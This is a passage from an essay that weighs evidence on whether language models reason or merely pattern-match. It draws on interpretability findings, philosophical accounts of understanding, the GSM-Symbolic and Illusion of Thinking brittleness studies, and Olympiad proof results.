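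Researchers can read all the weights of an open model, so in one sense they have a complete account of it. But Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that without interpretation, Marr's middle level, that of representation and algorithm, has only a trivial answer: the vectors are the representations, and the whole calculation is the algorithm. Describing the system only by its training goal is no more informative. Kelly compares this to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

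Whether a procedure counts as reasoning also depends on the definition of reasoning. Millière and Buckner survey several accounts. According to the philosopher Paul Boghossian, a thinker reasons only if they take their premises to support their conclusion. If models have no beliefs, no discovery about their circuits could show that they reason in this sense. Another account requires sentence-like representations and rules that preserve truth whatever the subject. The most permissive accounts, which aim to include animals, accept rules of thumb if these are general and respond to the structure of a situation.

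The heads in Llama3-70B probably satisfy the permissive accounts for their one simple task. Millière and Buckner also cite a study in which Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to follow chains of assignments in short programs, such as "a = 5, b = a, c = b". During training, the model replaced shortcuts tied to particular content with a mechanism that worked for any variables and values. It is unclear whether the model's vectors have the sentence-like structure that the stricter account requires. Evidence from inside a model can therefore show which procedure it uses, but not which definition of reasoning we should adopt.

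### A claim that excludes nothing

Under the any-mechanism version of the pattern-matching claim, anything made of parts that respond to patterns is a pattern-matcher. That includes a table of word pairs, the network that adds by rotation and the deduction program, so no discovery about a mechanism could count against this version of the claim.

The description "pattern-matcher" would also fit a brain. A nerve cell receives signals through many connections of different strengths and fires when they add up to enough, which is roughly how an MLP neuron works. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept this consequence, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to contrast models with people, because a description that fits every brain can't show that models lack an ability people have.

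That conclusion requires an added restriction, for example that the patterns are only sequences of words, or that each rule works only for particular content. The claim then becomes one of the stricter versions, and findings from inside a model can again be evidence against it.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz set out what researchers would have to find inside a model to say that it understands something. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its aspects are connected. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a system connects.

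| Kind of understanding | What the system connects | What researchers should find inside | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The many appearances of one thing | A feature that responds to all of them and affects the output | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State-of-the-world | Separate things, to form facts that may change | Links between features, or an internal state that the model updates and uses | The Othello board |
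| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A compact circuit that gives the right answer for a whole class of inputs | Addition modulo 113 |

A sceptic can argue that any system that predicts text well must contain quantities that track what the text is about, so finding one may not show that the system has a concept. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the bridge feature is most active only when the bridge is present, and that it changes what the model writes. This is a good answer if a concept is whatever plays that role, but it won't persuade someone who agrees with Bender that a system trained only on the forms of language cannot learn meaning.

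Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection to the idea that a network can understand states of the world. A suitable program could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers even if the model has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. The Othello board might be present in the network in the same way. They reply that a linear probe can read the board, that the internal layout resembles the real one, and that editing the internal board changes the network's moves.

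Editing is normally the best evidence that a network uses a representation, but it doesn't fully answer this objection, because changing the winds that make up a jet stream would also change a climate model's forecast. The simplicity of the probe that can read the board does more to distinguish the two cases. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that Othello is a small, closed world, so success there doesn't guarantee that a model can keep track of the real one.

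Evidence that a model has learned a principle, such as the addition circuit, shows only a rule fixed in training. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallized understanding and contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while working on a new kind of problem. They mention critics such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, who describe models as combining heuristics or "program templates" from training. Beckmann and Queloz think a learned template can still amount to understanding, but they treat fluid understanding as a separate question, which the addition circuit does not answer. A model that contains a good rule also may not rely on it in a given case, because several mechanisms can contribute to one answer.

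### Why internal findings need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that findings inside a model are too fragile to interpret until researchers connect them with what the model does in many different situations. They mainly criticise studies that look for beliefs, desires and intentions. These studies typically list the features of a belief, such as tracking the truth and guiding action, and then look for an internal state that has them.

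Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Friedman and Duede point out that the direction might mark what the model accepts rather than what it believes. A lawyer, for example, can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. Acceptance and belief lead to the same words in court, but they can lead to different behavior elsewhere, because what we accept depends on the practical stakes, while what we believe should depend on the evidence. To tell which state a system is in, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see how it behaves. Some probes have failed a much simpler test. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to detect the truth of a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

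Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and researchers had studied how they respond to signals applied to the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, researchers learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that reach a smaller area of the body. When researchers applied signals to a smaller area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

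This argument applies only partly to the pattern-matching claim. Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" through Texas is a question about mechanism, not belief, and replacing Texas with California answered it for that prompt. The evidence was the changed answer, so the experiment also relied on behaviour. But Friedman and Duede are right that a few prompts can't show how general such a step is. They doubt that interpretability will provide the largest part of the explanation, but they don't dismiss it.

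Relying on behaviour alone has its own problems. Davies and Khakzar recall that psychologists in the 1950s tried to explain people entirely through stimulus and response, but couldn't account for language learning or working memory that way. Davies and Khakzar consider the study of behaviour and the study of internal mechanisms complementary.

### The brittleness studies of 2024 and 2025

A model can pass a test for the wrong reason, such as when the questions were in its training data. It can also fail for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner therefore distinguish performance from competence. Two studies by Apple researchers, which sceptics often cite, show how hard it is to infer competence from performance.

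In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and generated 50 test sets, each containing one version of every question with new names and numbers. A model that had learned the methods should do about equally well on every set. But the scores of the 25 models varied between sets, by about 15 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini, and 21 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The researchers suspected that some original questions had leaked into the training data. For GPT-4o, however, the drop was negligible.

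In a harder test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail that didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for the worst affected. Models often did no better even when shown eight worked examples of the same question without the extra detail. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning was probably mostly pattern matching.

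The heuristics version predicts mistakes like this subtraction, since a rule that turns "but five of them" into "minus five" would usually work in school problems. GPT-4o performed steadily with new numbers, which is evidence against the lookup version for that model. The researchers wrote that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much, but they didn't test any schoolchildren, and irrelevant content misleads people too.

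Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles of adjustable size to test models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five discs (31 moves), but models began to fail at eight (255 moves). On every puzzle, accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no difference.

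*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replies that a long solution isn't the same as a hard problem. It reports preliminary tests in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, wrote a program to solve the puzzle with 15 discs, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full solution has 32,767 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions that the models may have reasoned less because they implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish.

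The programs show that the models could state a correct procedure that they failed to carry out move by move. This isn't evidence that the models worked out the procedure themselves, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Length can't be the whole explanation for the failures, since a list of 255 moves would have fitted easily into the 64,000 tokens available.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, yet failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. In River Crossing, pairs of people share a small boat, and rules restrict who can be together. (With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so failures at those sizes don't count as evidence about reasoning.) Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. The *Comment* suggests instead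 that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among many options. Both explanations fit the scores, and only examining the inside of the model could distinguish between them.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object to treating any such failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, because abilities come in degrees. In one case they describe, GPT-3.5 could predict that someone would be misled by a bag labelled "chocolate" that contained popcorn, but it made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. Researchers later found that stating what a person can see through a transparent bag fixed many errors of this kind. The models had apparently lacked the knowledge that people can see what is inside such a bag, rather than any ability to represent beliefs.

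### What Olympiad proofs rule out

The models in those studies are now old, and AI systems have since solved much harder problems than the one about counting kiwis. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students solve advanced problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics. An earlier system, AlphaProof, reached silver-medal level with formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step.

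The Olympiad sets new problems each year, so a model can't simply retrieve finished proofs from its training text. This rules out the lookup version for this work, if lookup means retrieving finished answers. The models surely retrieve known techniques and combine them, as mathematicians do, but retrieval doesn't explain how they choose the right techniques and make them fit.

The word-statistics version does even worse, because text that merely resembles a proof won't pass a proof checker. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time but never notices its errors would complete a 500-step proof only about once in 150 attempts. Mirzadeh and colleagues mentioned this compounding of errors as a reason to consider models unreliable. Systems that write long, correct proofs must therefore be extremely accurate or be able to find and repair their mistakes. Checking software and repeated attempts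 may account for some of this success, so the proofs are evidence about whole systems and not just about the models. But there are far too many possible proofs to search at random, so the models must have proposed good steps.

The proofs are weaker evidence against the view that models succeed only on problems close to their training examples. The problems are new, but many past contest problems call for similar techniques. For the same reason, Olympiad results don't settle whether a model has fluid understanding, which requires discovering a new principle.

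The proofs are also consistent with the heuristics version. A huge collection of narrow rules might suggest promising steps, and the model might turn them into an exact proof by writing, checking and trying again. Mathematicians also use hunches to find proofs. If models do work this way, the proofs show that a system built from heuristics can produce exact solutions to new problems. The any-mechanism version is consistent with the proofs too, as it would be with any result.

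The mechanisms that researchers have explained are far from accounting for these achievements. Most published mechanisms describe a single pass through a smaller or older model, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku adding two numbers or an eight-layer network choosing an Othello move. To produce an Olympiad proof, a model has to write out many steps and build on them. The known circuits don't explain how a model chooses a promising approach or detects that an intermediate claim is false.

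Researchers can't close this gap just by reading what the models write. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. In some experiments, models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. A computer-checked proof is more trustworthy because every step has to be valid. But it contains only the finished argument, not the choices and failed attempts that led to it, which a theory of the mechanism would have to explain.
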